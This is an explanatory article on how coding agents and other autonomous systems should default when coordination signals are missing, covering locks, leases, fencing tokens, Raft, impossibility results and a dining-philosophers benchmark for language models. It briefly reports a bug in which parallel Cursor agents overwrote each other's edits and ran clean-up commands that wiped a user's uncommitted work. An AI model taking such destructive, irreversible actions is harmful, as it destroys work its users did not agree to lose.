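# Default behaviours for autonomous agents sharing a workspace without coordination signals

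## The choice between yielding, proceeding and escalating

Software agents and robots often share files, databases, warehouse floors and roads. They usually have coordination signals, such as file locks, messages, shared task lists or traffic lights, that indicate what the others are doing or intend to do. An agent's default is what it does when it has no usable signal. It can yield so that another agent can act, proceed without knowing whether anyone else is acting on the same thing, or escalate the decision to a person or a coordinating system.

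Suppose a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands, has to correct how an online shop applies discount codes. The code it has to change is all in pricing.py. When the agent opens the file, it finds half-finished edits that it did not make. A function has a new name in two of the five places that call it, and a new block of logic stops midway. The file would look the same whether the edits came from another agent that is still working and will save again in thirty seconds, one that crashed an hour ago, or one that considered the work finished and moved on.

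Programmers usually keep such files in a git repository, which stores them along with their history as a series of saved snapshots called commits. A branch is a line of commits that can develop separately from others, and a merge combines two branches. The edits in pricing.py are uncommitted, meaning they exist on disk but not in any commit. Git therefore has no author or date for them, and usually no copy to restore if another program overwrites them. A repository can also have several working directories, called worktrees, so two agents can each edit their own copy of the files on different branches.

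Users and agents often change the same repository. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, analysed a public collection of real coding sessions and found that users had also changed the repository in 59.0% of them. Another agent can also make unexpected changes. *The Branch State Your Coding Agent Forgot to Check* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes two agents sharing a working directory, where one switches branches as part of its plan and changes the files the other is using.

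### Missing, stale and failed signals

The reason an agent has no usable signal matters. There may never have been one, as when two people each start an agent in the same directory without a lock or a task list. Silence is normal in that case, so the agent can infer nothing from it. It can only look for traces of other work, such as the time the file last changed.

In other cases a signal exists but may be stale (true when sent but no longer true). For example, a forty-minute-old entry in a task list might name another agent as the editor of pricing.py. How reliable that entry is depends on how long such edits usually take. Messages can go stale too. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that broadcasts a plan, a second that sends a correction, and a third that starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it.

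The channel itself can also fail, as when a message server goes down or a radio goes dead. An agent expecting messages then cannot tell whether nobody sent one or whether it got lost. Long delays have the same effect, because a message that is late enough may as well be lost, as Gilbert and Lynch point out in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. Unlike an old task-list entry, a broken channel tends to cut off many agents at once, so they all fall back on their defaults at the same moment.

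### The defaults and their variants

Each default comes in more than one form.

| Default | Variant | What the agent does about pricing.py |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Wait | Leaves the file alone and checks it again later |
| Yield | Back off | Drops its attempt, releases anything it holds and retries after a pause |
| Yield | Take other work | Turns to a task that does not involve the file |
| Proceed | Act in place | Edits the file as it stands |
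| Proceed | Act on a private copy | Edits a copy in its own worktree and merges later |
| Escalate | Ask and stop | Reports the edits and does nothing until an answer comes |
| Escalate | Ask and carry on | Reports the edits and continues with whatever does not depend on the answer |

Working in a private copy mostly postpones conflicts until the merge. A new worktree starts from a commit, so it lacks other agents' uncommitted edits, and the agent may spend an hour on code that somebody else is replacing. Some resources are also hard to copy. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the examples of production databases and active computing clusters, which agents have to change in place.

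Rules for agents often combine yielding, proceeding and escalating. The practitioner's guide *Preserve Unowned Work* tells an agent to work around unrelated edits, and to stop and ask if somebody else's change blocks the task. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a more active form of asking, in which the agent submits a question and keeps working. It can also keep searching existing records for the answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer before the person gets to it.

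### What each default risks

Yielding can bring work to a standstill. In a deadlock, each agent waits for something another one holds. For example, one agent has pricing.py and needs the test file, while the other has the test file and needs pricing.py. In a livelock, the agents keep acting or giving way to each other, but none makes progress. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) addresses livelock in a system called STORM. STORM uses no locks at first. It gives every file a version number and rejects a write if the file has changed since the writer read it, which is known as optimistic concurrency control. Two agents can then repeatedly invalidate each other's edits, so STORM briefly reserves the file for the agent whose write it has just rejected.

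An agent can also wait too long. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code 354 programming tasks, with and without the ability to start helper agents, and examined all 1,062 runs that allowed helpers. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. It divided the program's commands among 20 helpers and waited for the whole batch, assuming that a helper could take up to two hours. Two helpers had reported back by minute 27. The main agent did nothing more before the deadline, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

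An agent that proceeds may damage the work through a stale read, which is a decision based on a value that another agent has since changed. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads utils.py and writes code that calls a function in it, while a second agent renames that function. Each does its own task correctly, but the program no longer runs. This is more likely with language models because they think for seconds or minutes between reading a file and making a write that takes milliseconds, which gives other agents plenty of time to change the file.

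A lost update is a change that another agent overwrites without having seen it. If two agents read the same version of utils.py and each saves a whole new version, the later save erases the earlier agent's work. Conflicting edits are a broader class that includes any incompatible changes by different agents, whether they touch the same lines or only contradict each other in effect. Automatic merging does not prevent them. The workspace in *AgentRoom* (2026) merges simultaneous edits character by character without losing any, but two agents can still insert incompatible definitions of a function at the same spot. The merge keeps both definitions, and the program does not compile.

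Agents that proceed without knowing what others have done also duplicate work. In a Claude Code run that Li and colleagues describe, the main agent kept replacing stalled helpers and giving the replacements the same instructions. The replacements reread the source and repeated the tests their predecessors had run. When the deadline arrived after four such attempts, the main program file did not exist.

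Across all the runs, Li and colleagues counted 804 coordination failures. Uncoordinated writes to the same or related files were the largest of their 13 subcategories, at 26.5%. A main agent was directing the helpers and could have kept them apart, so these figures don't measure how agents behave without any signal. Collisions also don't always ruin the result. In one Codex run, a helper replaced the main agent's program file with a different design, but the main agent noticed, reconciled the two and still passed the official test.

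An agent that acts in place must also judge the edits it found. Tan and colleagues inserted small, plausible but wrong edits into code that nine models were repairing, with a message attributing each edit to the user. The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, lost less than two points each, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the wrong code remained at the end. The test is harsh, because most edits by real colleagues are not designed to break the task. But these models were told about the change, whereas the agent at pricing.py was not.

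Escalating takes time, much of it the supervisor's. One person may be watching many agents, for example through Anthropic's *agent view*, a screen in Claude Code that sorts sessions into those that need input, those still working and those that have finished. Every question in such a queue delays the others. In the model by Wang and colleagues, a person who is available half the time answers one question per period. If two tasks can do nothing without an answer, the second waits on average two periods longer than it would if it had the person to itself. The answer may also be unhelpful. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that people answer correctly 80% of the time, uninformatively 15% and wrongly 5%.

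### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of requirement for concurrent programs. Safety means that something bad will not happen, for example that no agent overwrites another's work. Liveness means that something good must eventually happen, for example that the discount code is corrected. Gilbert and Lynch compare a quiet room, which is perfectly safe, with a busy pub, which is lively but where bad things may happen along with the good.

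When communication is unreliable, a service that runs on several servers cannot guarantee both that every answer is correct and that every request gets one. Gilbert and Lynch sketch a proof. Suppose a network failure cuts one server off from the rest, and a client then asks one of the remaining servers for the current value of a record. Just before the request, the isolated server may have accepted either of two new values. The server that has to reply has the same information in both cases, and waiting will not help. It can either reply and risk being wrong, or never reply.

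The agent at pricing.py is in much the same position. If it waits, it harms nobody's edits and may never fix the discounts. If it proceeds, the fix gets done, possibly over the top of somebody's work. Escalation helps because a person may have another source of information, such as a look at whether the other agent's process is still running. If nobody answers, asking and stopping amounts to waiting. (Deadlock is an odd case. Theorists count its absence as a safety property, because a program enters the stuck state at a definite moment, though in practice what people notice is that the work never finishes.)

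The proof is about guarantees, so a default could still be right most of the time, and different parts of the workspace could have different defaults. Gilbert and Lynch note that designers often divide a system into parts with different trade-offs. An agent could likewise wait before touching a payments database but edit the documentation freely.

### An illustrative cost rule

A simple rule shows how the stakes bear on the choice. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration. Let p be the chance that another agent is active on the file and C the cost of a collision, in minutes of work. The agent proceeds when

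p × C < cost of waiting, and p × C < cost of asking.

Otherwise it takes the cheaper of waiting and asking. Suppose that waiting costs 20 minutes and asking costs 10.

| Chance another agent is active (p) | Cost of a collision (C) | Expected cost of proceeding | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | Proceed |
| 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Ask |
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | Ask |

If a collision would waste 60 minutes, the agent switches from proceeding to asking at p = 10/60, or about 0.17. If there is nobody to ask, it switches from proceeding to waiting at p = 20/60, or about 0.33.

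The 600-minute case represents a collision that destroys unrecoverable work. A user of the code editor Cursor described such a loss in a bug report, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*. Agents working in parallel overwrote each other's edits, and the clean-up commands that followed reportedly wiped earlier work that the user had never committed. Uncommitted work also means that p needs care, because if whoever edited pricing.py has crashed, nobody is active, but deleting the edits still destroys something that somebody may want. Frequent commits, which tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree* recommends, lower C, as does copying the file before changing it, which takes seconds.

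Rules of this form have a long history. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from a user's email the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on the costs and benefits, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In one of the methods in *PACT* (2026), on robots that assist people, the robot asks when an estimated probability exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. With the numbers above, that ratio is again 10/60.

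The threshold for acting without asking can change a lot with the loss assigned to a question. In the example in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, a question adds 3 units of loss. A robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask first, because its expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts on the diagnosis. At 80%, it should act, because the expected losses are 4.8 and 3.0. The break-even point is 59%. It drops to 24% if a question adds 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

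An agent that can keep working while it waits for an answer also loses less time by asking. Wang and colleagues show that this can increase the supervisor's workload. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do should first search the records for the missing information. If it has one extra unit of independent work, it should ask at once, and the chance that the supervisor has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

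### When every agent follows the same rule

The value of p depends on what the other agents do by default, although the rule treats it as fixed. Those agents may well be copies of the same software with the same instructions, and they may also be drawn to the same place. *AgentRoom* calculates how often agents would pick the same file if they chose independently, and treats the result as a lower bound because a shared task steers them towards the same files.

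Suppose two agents reach pricing.py at the same moment and find it untouched. Each knows from experience that the file is free nine times out of ten, so it sets p at 0.1, expects to lose 6 minutes on average by proceeding, and goes ahead. They collide and lose 60 minutes.

If both agents ask a person about the same file, that person gets two questions, and neither agent can work out alone which should be answered first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on an agent's own task always gives the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing information in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If only these two tasks are waiting, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should start with B, because A's agent will probably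 find its answer in the records, leaving the person free for the third task.

Now suppose nobody is available to ask and each agent puts p at 0.5. Each expects to lose 30 minutes by proceeding and 20 by waiting, so both wait. Twenty minutes later the file has not changed, so each agent repeats the calculation with the same numbers and both wait again. This continues until a difference between them, such as a fixed order of priority or a random draw, lets one proceed.

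## A lock whose holder has gone silent

A lock can settle which of two identical agents goes first. If agents A and B both request the lock on pricing.py, the lock service might grant it to A, and B waits until A releases it. But A may stop responding before then. If A has crashed and the lock never expires, B will wait forever. If A is only slow and B breaks the lock, both will be changing the file.

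B cannot tell whether the lock is stale. The same problem arises when several computers share a database or storage system, and researchers have worked on it since the 1980s.

### Crashed or merely slow

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that a group of processes (running programs) may never reach a decision if they cannot tell whether one of them has crashed or is only slow. In the consensus problem, every process starts with a 0 or a 1 and may decide once, irrevocably, on 0 or 1. All processes that decide must choose the same value. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out a protocol that always picks 0. Breaking a lock requires a similar decision, where 0 means that A keeps the lock and 1 means that B takes over.

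The proof makes four assumptions:

- The system is asynchronous. Processes may run at any speed, and messages may take any length of time and arrive out of order. There are no synchronised clocks, so a process cannot use timeouts, and it has no other way to detect a crash.
- The network is reliable. Every message to a working process eventually arrives, intact and exactly once.
- The protocol is deterministic. A process's state and the message it receives fix what it does next.
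- At most one process crashes, without warning. No process sends false messages.

Under these assumptions, no protocol can guarantee both that the processes never reach different decisions and that at least one eventually decides. Gilbert and Lynch's argument about an isolated server relied on a network failure, but here the network loses no messages.

The proof follows open states of the whole system, meaning those from which either decision is still possible (the paper calls them bivalent). At least one starting state must be open. If none were, the starting values would always settle the outcome. The starting states can be lined up so that neighbours differ in only one process's value, so somewhere in the line a state that leads to 0 would sit next to one that leads to 1, with only the value of some process p differing between them. If p is silent from the start, the other processes have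 the same information in both states and must decide without p, because it might have crashed. They therefore decide the same way in both, which contradicts the assumption that the two states lead to different decisions.

The remaining step is to show that the system can stay open. If delivering a waiting message would settle the outcome no matter what happened first, there would be a moment when delivering it at once leads to 0, say, but letting one other step happen first leads to 1. If the two steps happen at different processes, their order doesn't affect the resulting state, so the outcomes cannot differ. If they happen at the same process p, p could fall silent at that moment, and the others would again have to decide without it. But p may only be slow, and when it resumes, its next steps could still lead to either outcome, including the one the others have ruled out.

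An unlucky series of delays can therefore keep the system undecided forever, even though every message arrives and no process crashes. This can happen because a process might crash. If crashes were impossible, each process could wait to hear from all the others and then apply a fixed rule.

The theorem does not establish how likely such delays are, and Fischer and colleagues did not think it made the problem unsolvable in practice. They suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1 instead of certainty. They also gave a protocol that always works if more than half of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later. The difficulty is a process that stops partway through, as A may have done with the lock.

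### Acting on a suspicion

A timeout lets B guess whether A has crashed. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), worked out how good such guesses have to be. In their model, each process has a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it suspects have crashed. The detector can be wrong and can change its list repeatedly, and two processes can have different lists.

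If a majority of the processes keep working, consensus is possible with a detector that has two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that, from some time on, each crashed process is permanently suspected by at least one working process. Accuracy means that, from some time on, one particular working process is not suspected by any working process. The detector may go on wrongly suspecting all the others. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg proved in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus* that no detector providing less information would be enough.

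Most real detectors use timeouts. Every process regularly sends a message to show that it is alive, and the others suspect it if they hear nothing for a set time. Suppose B allows 30 seconds and A is silent for 45. B suspects A after 30 seconds, then removes it from its list of suspects when A's message arrives at 45. B also lengthens the timeout, perhaps to 60 seconds. In a fully asynchronous system the next pause could always be longer than the new timeout, so the impossibility result stands. In many practical systems the timeouts eventually become long enough, and they only have to stay accurate until the processes have made their decision.

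A wrong suspicion can delay algorithms of this kind indefinitely (a loss of liveness, in Lamport's terms), but it cannot make two processes decide differently (a loss of safety). By contrast, if B edits pricing.py when its timeout runs out, a wrong suspicion can destroy A's work.

Chandra and Toueg also mention a blunter method. When a system called Isis wrongly suspected that a process had crashed, it forced that process to crash, which made the suspicion correct. A supervisor of coding agents could do the same by killing A's process before giving the file to B, but whatever A was working out would be lost.

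### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed rights to use copies of files that expire automatically. A workstation that fetched a program from the file server also received a lease, for example for 10 seconds, during which it could reuse its copy without checking with the server. Before installing a new version of the program, the server waited until every leaseholder had approved the change or its lease had expired. A crashed workstation could therefore delay the change by at most 10 seconds.

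Lock services apply the same idea to the right to change something. If A crashes, its lock expires and B can take over without knowing what happened to A.

Leases depend on the server's and holder's clocks running at nearly the same rate. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may treat a lease as expired while the holder still relies on it. The opposite errors only cause extra messages.

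Accurate clocks are still not enough, because the holder may be unable to check its clock. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes how a paused process can overwrite another process's work. The timeline below adds times to that scenario.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A takes a 30-second lease on the file and reads it |
| 5 s | A pauses |
| 30 s | A's lease expires |
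| 32 s | B takes a lease and reads the file |
| 40 s | B writes its new version |
| 50 s | A resumes after 45 seconds and writes its own version over B's |

B's change is now a lost update. Nothing went wrong with the lock service, which never gave out two leases at once.

A could check the time just before writing, but it might still pause between the check and the write. Kleppmann lists many causes of such pauses. Some programming languages stop a program to clear unused memory, usually briefly but sometimes for minutes, and the database HBase once had a bug of this kind. A slow disk or a crowded processor can also pause a program. Even if A never pauses, the network may delay its write. In one incident at GitHub, messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

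### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann proposes having the storage system refuse late writes. Each time the lock service grants a lease, it also issues a fencing token, a number higher than any it has issued before. The holder attaches the token to every request, and the storage system rejects any request whose token is lower than the highest it has processed.

In the timeline, suppose A's token is 33 and B's is 34. B's write at 40 seconds carries 34, and the storage system records that number. When A's write arrives at 50 seconds with 33, the storage system rejects it. The check does not depend on whether A crashed, paused or had a slow network.

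A reader called idelvall pointed out in the comments on Kleppmann's article that the order of events matters. Suppose A resumes at 35 seconds, after B has taken its lease but before B has written anything. If the storage system has not yet received token 34, it accepts A's write. At 40 seconds it also accepts B's write, which replaces A's change with a version based on the older file. Kleppmann agreed that this case looked risky. Sending tokens with reads too would prevent it, because the storage system would have received token 34 with B's read at 32 seconds, before A resumed. Checking that the file is still the version the writer read would also catch the problem.

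A random identifier could not replace the rising number in this scheme. If a request arrived with an unfamiliar identifier, the storage system could not determine whether it came from the newest holder or from an earlier one that had paused before making its first request.

### The dispute over Redlock

Kleppmann's article mainly criticised Redlock, a locking algorithm by Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of the data store Redis. Redlock was meant to keep locks available when some Redis servers were down. A client typically requests the same lock from five independent servers. If a majority grant it, the client holds the lock until a set time runs out.

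Kleppmann objected that Redlock produced no increasing number to use as a fencing token, and that its safety depended on timing. For example, suppose one client obtains the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3 out of five. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so its copy of the lock expires early. A second client can now obtain the lock from servers 3, 4 and 5, and both clients have a majority.

In a reply the next day, antirez (2016) argued that this required too much of the storage system. People often need a lock because they have no other control over what they are protecting. A program may be calling another company's service or moving a physical object, and neither can compare tokens. If the storage system can reject late writes by itself, a lock with strong guarantees may be unnecessary.

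For storage that can check a value before writing, antirez proposed using the random identifier that Redlock already gives each lock. The holder first stores its identifier alongside the data, and its later write succeeds only if the identifier is still there. This would also block A's late write in the timeline, because B would have replaced A's identifier before A woke up. Kleppmann called a similar scheme "a viable approach" in the comments, but added that a lock might be overkill if the only aim was to manage writes.

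On timing, antirez replied that Redlock needs servers to measure durations at roughly the same rate, for example within 10%, but does not need their clocks to show the same time. He said administrators can avoid sudden clock jumps, and conceded that Redis should switch to a type of clock that never jumps. Kleppmann had also described a client that pauses while the servers' answers are on their way and wakes up with an expired lock. Antirez pointed out that Redlock checks the elapsed time again after the answers arrive and discards an expired lock. Kleppmann admitted he had missed this check, but noted that a pause just after it would cause the same problem.

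Sanfilippo was right that such a late pause threatens every lock that expires, not just Redlock. That makes the check in the storage system more important, because an expiring lock makes collisions rare but cannot rule them out where no such check is possible. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, which introduces a lock with built-in fencing tokens, also says that all of a system's components must take part in the protocol. A later summary on Sanfilippo's domain, *The Redlock Algorithm*, recommends fencing or a consensus system where a lock violation would be catastrophic, and describes Redlock as reasonable for most other uses.

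How much protection a lock needs depends on what happens when it fails. Kleppmann distinguishes locks for efficiency, whose failure might add five cents to a computing bill, from locks for correctness, whose failure might corrupt a file or lead to the wrong dose of a drug. Kleppmann considers a single Redis server enough for an efficiency lock. In the cost rule for pricing.py, the cost of collision C is low for efficiency locks and high for correctness locks.

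### When five servers split three and two

The lock service can also fail, so operators often run it on several servers that keep identical records. If a network failure divides the servers, each group, like B, cannot tell whether the silent servers have crashed or are still working normally.

Under majority consensus, a group of servers may change the records only if it contains more than half of all the servers, counting those it cannot reach. When five servers split into groups of three and two, the three keep accepting changes and the two stop. Two separate groups cannot both contain three of the five, so neither has to find out why the other is silent.

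*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, which was designed to be easier to understand than earlier algorithms. One server acts as leader and records every change in a log, which the other servers copy. A change becomes final, or committed, once the leader has copied it to a majority of servers. The leader also sends regular messages, called heartbeats, to show that it is still running. A server that receives nothing from the leader for a certain time starts an election. Each election begins a new numbered term, and each server has one vote per term, so at most one candidate can win a majority in that term.

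Suppose the leader, server 1, is cut off together with server 2. Server 3 stops receiving server 1's messages, starts a new term, and becomes leader with votes from servers 4 and 5. Server 1 may keep acting as leader. It can accept a change and copy it to server 2, but it cannot reach a third server, so the change never becomes final. When the network recovers, server 1 receives a message with the higher term number and steps down, and the new leader's entries replace any conflicting ones in server 1's log. Servers also reject requests with an old term number, much as a storage system rejects an old fencing token.

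If the leader is on the larger side, it carries on as before. The two isolated servers keep calling elections that neither can win.

Users who can reach only the two isolated servers cannot make changes until the connection returns. According to *The Raft Consensus Algorithm*, a set of lecture notes, a server that isn't the leader rejects requests, and the client tries others until it finds the leader. These users may never find the current leader. If they reach the old one, they may submit a change, get no confirmation, and later find that the change has disappeared. The isolated servers still have a copy of the data, but it may be stale because the larger group may have changed the data since. Sometimes no group can proceed, for example if four servers split into two pairs.

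Raft also has to deal with identical servers all calling an election at the same moment, in which case each votes for itself and none wins. Ongaro and Ousterhout first tried ranking the servers in a fixed order, but they kept finding new problems, such as a lower-ranked server repeatedly interrupting an election. They settled on random waiting times, usually between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so that one server generally starts before the others.

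They tested this by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server group under conditions that encouraged split votes. When every server waited exactly 150 milliseconds, electing a new leader always took more than 10 seconds. When the waiting times varied by up to 5 milliseconds, the median time without a leader was 287 milliseconds. With up to 50 milliseconds of variation, the longest time without a leader in 1,000 trials was 513 milliseconds.

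### Agents that are silent while working

Raft works well when a server's normal silences are much shorter than its timeout, and the timeout is much shorter than the usual time between crashes. Ongaro and Ousterhout give typical figures of 0.5 to 20 milliseconds for a round of messages, 10 to 500 milliseconds for the timeout, and several months between crashes. Something is therefore probably wrong with a server that has been silent for 300 milliseconds.

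A coding agent may not touch a file for ten minutes because it is reasoning, running tests or waiting for a helper. Its silence says much less. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of the agents holding a lock have crashed, and that 20% of the working ones go ten minutes without any visible activity. After ten silent minutes, the probability that an agent has crashed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.21.

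If B assumed a crash, it would be wrong in almost four cases out of five. If only one working server in 10,000 were ever silent for as long as its timeout, the same calculation would give a 99.8% chance that a silent server had crashed.

A separate heartbeat can improve these odds. The program that runs the language model can send one every few seconds while the model is thinking, which shows that the agent's process is alive. But the heartbeat would continue even if the agent were stuck in a loop or had moved on to another task. If the model itself has to send the heartbeat, it may fail to do so, just as agents sometimes fail to release locks.

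Agents on the same computer have another advantage over the processes in the impossibility proof, because they can usually check with the operating system whether a process still exists. B could therefore find out quickly that A's process has ended, although a process that still exists may be hung.

Paused programs and language models have similar problems with late writes. A model that has been reasoning for 45 minutes may still treat a 30-minute claim as valid, because its context contains the grant but no sign that the time has passed. Checking just before the write is more useful for agents than in Kleppmann's example, though, because most of the delay comes while the model decides what to write. If the editing tool checks the claim when it receives the edit, the claim has little time to lapse unnoticed before the write. The edit may still be based on an old version of the file, so the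 tool has to check for that separately.

Majority voting is harder to apply to the agents themselves. Raft needs a known list of servers, and a server that crashes still counts towards the total. Coding agents start and finish all the time, so it is often unclear which ones to count. Agents on several computers can instead use a lock service whose servers run Raft. On a single computer, a shared directory of claims may be enough.

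### Choosing an expiry time

A short lease frees the file soon after a crash. It also expires more often while its holder is still working, unless the holder renews it. For Gray and Cheriton, the main cost of short leases was the traffic from renewals. If a workstation reads files R times per second and each lease lasts t seconds, the first read after an expiry requires a renewal and the following R × t reads do not. The renewal traffic is then

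1 / (1 + R × t)

of what it would be if the workstation checked with the server at every read. They measured R = 0.864 while recompiling a file server. A 10-second lease therefore cut this traffic to about 10%, and a 30-second lease would cut it to about 4%. Since most of the savings came in the first few seconds, they recommended a lease of about 10 seconds.

Computers can renew leases automatically, so a short term costs them little. A coding agent without automatic renewal may lose its claim in the middle of its work. Suppose B is waiting for A's file, there is a 5% chance that A crashes just after taking its claim, and a collision costs C minutes of work. With an expiry time of T minutes, the expected cost is

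0.05 × T + 0.95 × (chance that a working A overruns T) × C.

The table's chances of overrunning are invented. The last two columns compare a collision that wastes 60 minutes with one that wastes 10. The smaller loss might occur because the storage system rejects the late write and A only has to redo part of its work.

| Expiry time (T) | Chance that a working A overruns | Expected cost if C = 60 | Expected cost if C = 10 |
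|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 30% | 17.4 min | 3.1 min |
| 15 min | 10% | 6.5 min | 1.7 min |
| 30 min | 3% | 3.2 min | 1.8 min |
| 60 min | 1% | 3.6 min | 3.1 min |

Of these four times, 30 minutes is best if a collision would do a lot of harm, and 15 if it would do little. Rejecting late writes reduces the harm, which makes shorter claims practical.

Automatic renewal also allows a shorter expiry time, but it can keep a file locked for an agent that no longer needs it. Gray and Cheriton noticed the same problem with idle workstations, which could keep renewing leases on files nobody was reading and so delay other people's changes.

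### Tools that let claims lapse

Several tools now let coding agents claim files for a limited time. With *dibs* (2026), by the developer polymatx, an agent claims a file or directory and gives a reason. The claim lasts 30 minutes by default and 24 hours at most, and the agent can renew it. The tool stores claims in a directory shared by all worktrees of a repository on the same computer. An agent that asks for a claimed file learns who has it, why, and when the claim expires, along with advice to wait, work elsewhere or contact the holder. Because every claim expires, agents waiting for each other's files also stop waiting eventually.

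When agent A's claim on a file lapses, *dibs* records the expiry in a journal and another agent, B, can claim the file. A may keep working without noticing. An optional add-on for Claude Code checks each edit and blocks it if another agent has a claim on the file. If A resumes while B holds the claim, the add-on blocks A's edit and tells the model about B. But if B has already finished and released the file, no claim remains and A can overwrite B's work. A fencing token would still block A, because the storage system keeps the highest token number after B releases the file. The add-on also allows all edits if *dibs* cannot run, so that a broken tool does not stop work.

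*Agent Fridge* (2026) uses shorter claims (15 minutes in its introductory example) and heartbeats that extend them. An agent can also have the tool run a command, renew the claim while the command runs, and release it afterwards, even if the command fails. The next process that checks an expired claim removes it. In one of the project's tests, six processes compete for a newly expired claim, and exactly one gets it.

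If A returns late, *Agent Fridge* has an error code to report that A's lease has expired, and A can check whether a file is its own, someone else's or unclaimed. But the system is advisory by default, so nothing stops an agent from editing without checking. The project offers optional add-ons for stricter enforcement.

When a claim expires, the file stays as its holder left it. If A crashed halfway through changing pricing.py, B is now allowed to edit the file but will find A's unfinished work in it. With *dibs*, B can at least check the journal to see who had claimed the file.

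## An experiment on deadlock: language models as dining philosophers

Expiring locks deal with a holder that has crashed. Agents that are all running normally can also deadlock, if each holds something another needs. The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra set as an exam exercise in 1965.

Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down afterwards. The philosophers do not talk to each other. Suppose all five are copies of a program that takes the left fork and then the right, each as soon as it is free, and then eats.

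1. All the forks are on the table, so every philosopher finds the left fork free.
2. All five take their left forks at the same moment. Nobody gets in anyone's way, because no two philosophers have the same left fork.
3. Each reaches for the right fork, but the neighbour on that side is already holding it.
4. Each waits for that neighbour to finish eating. Nobody has started, so nobody will finish.

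A time limit does not necessarily help. If all five philosophers put their forks down after a minute and immediately start again, they will repeat the same steps forever, which is a livelock rather than a deadlock.

### Four conditions for deadlock

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, so removing any one of them prevents it.

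| Condition | At the table | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one philosopher can hold a fork | Give each agent its own copy |
| Hold and wait | A philosopher keeps one fork while waiting for the other | Take both forks together or neither |
| No preemption | Nobody can take a fork from someone else | Let claims expire |
| Circular wait | Each philosopher waits for the next, all the way round | Take forks in a fixed numerical order |

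Under the fixed order, each philosopher takes the lower-numbered fork first. Philosopher 1 sits between forks 1 and 2, philosopher 2 between forks 2 and 3, and so on, with philosopher 5 between forks 5 and 1. Philosophers 1 and 5 therefore both reach for fork 1, and whoever misses it waits without a fork. Fork 5 is still free, and the philosopher who takes it already has a lower-numbered fork and can eat.

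Coding agents could claim files in alphabetical order. In the earlier example of a deadlock over pricing.py and the test file, both agents would then have asked for pricing.py first, and the second would have waited without holding either file. But a coding agent often discovers halfway through a task that it needs other files. If one of them comes earlier in the alphabet than one it already holds, the agent has to release its files and claim everything again in order.

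A system can also let deadlocks happen and then break them. Databases that use locks often do this by cancelling one of the transactions involved. In *SyncPlan* (2026), agents follow chains of actions that can include waiting for a teammate. The system checks for deadlock at every frame and, if it finds one, has a coordinator make a new plan.

### How the benchmark works

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses language models as the dining philosophers. Each agent knows which forks it holds and whether the forks next to it are free, but cannot see the rest of the table. At each step it can take the left fork, take the right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. An agent with both forks eats for one step, then automatically releases them and is hungry again. The default instructions are to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly.

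In simultaneous mode, all agents decide from the same snapshot of the table. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. In sequential mode, the agents act one after another, and each sees the result of the previous action. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. Every agent acts at each step in simultaneous mode, but only one does in sequential mode, so with five agents, each gets up to 30 turns in simultaneous mode and up to six in sequential mode. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 episodes per condition.

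The benchmark records a deadlock when every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork. The episode ends at that point, even though an agent could still release its fork on the next turn. The deadlock rate therefore measures how often agents reach this state, but not whether they would escape it. The rate is also harder to interpret because the revised paper is inconsistent about how it counts episodes that reach the step limit.

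### Results when everyone acts at once

These are the results for five agents in simultaneous mode without messages. "Random play" means agents that choose their actions at random.

| Model | Episodes | Deadlock rate | 95% interval | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 0.455 |
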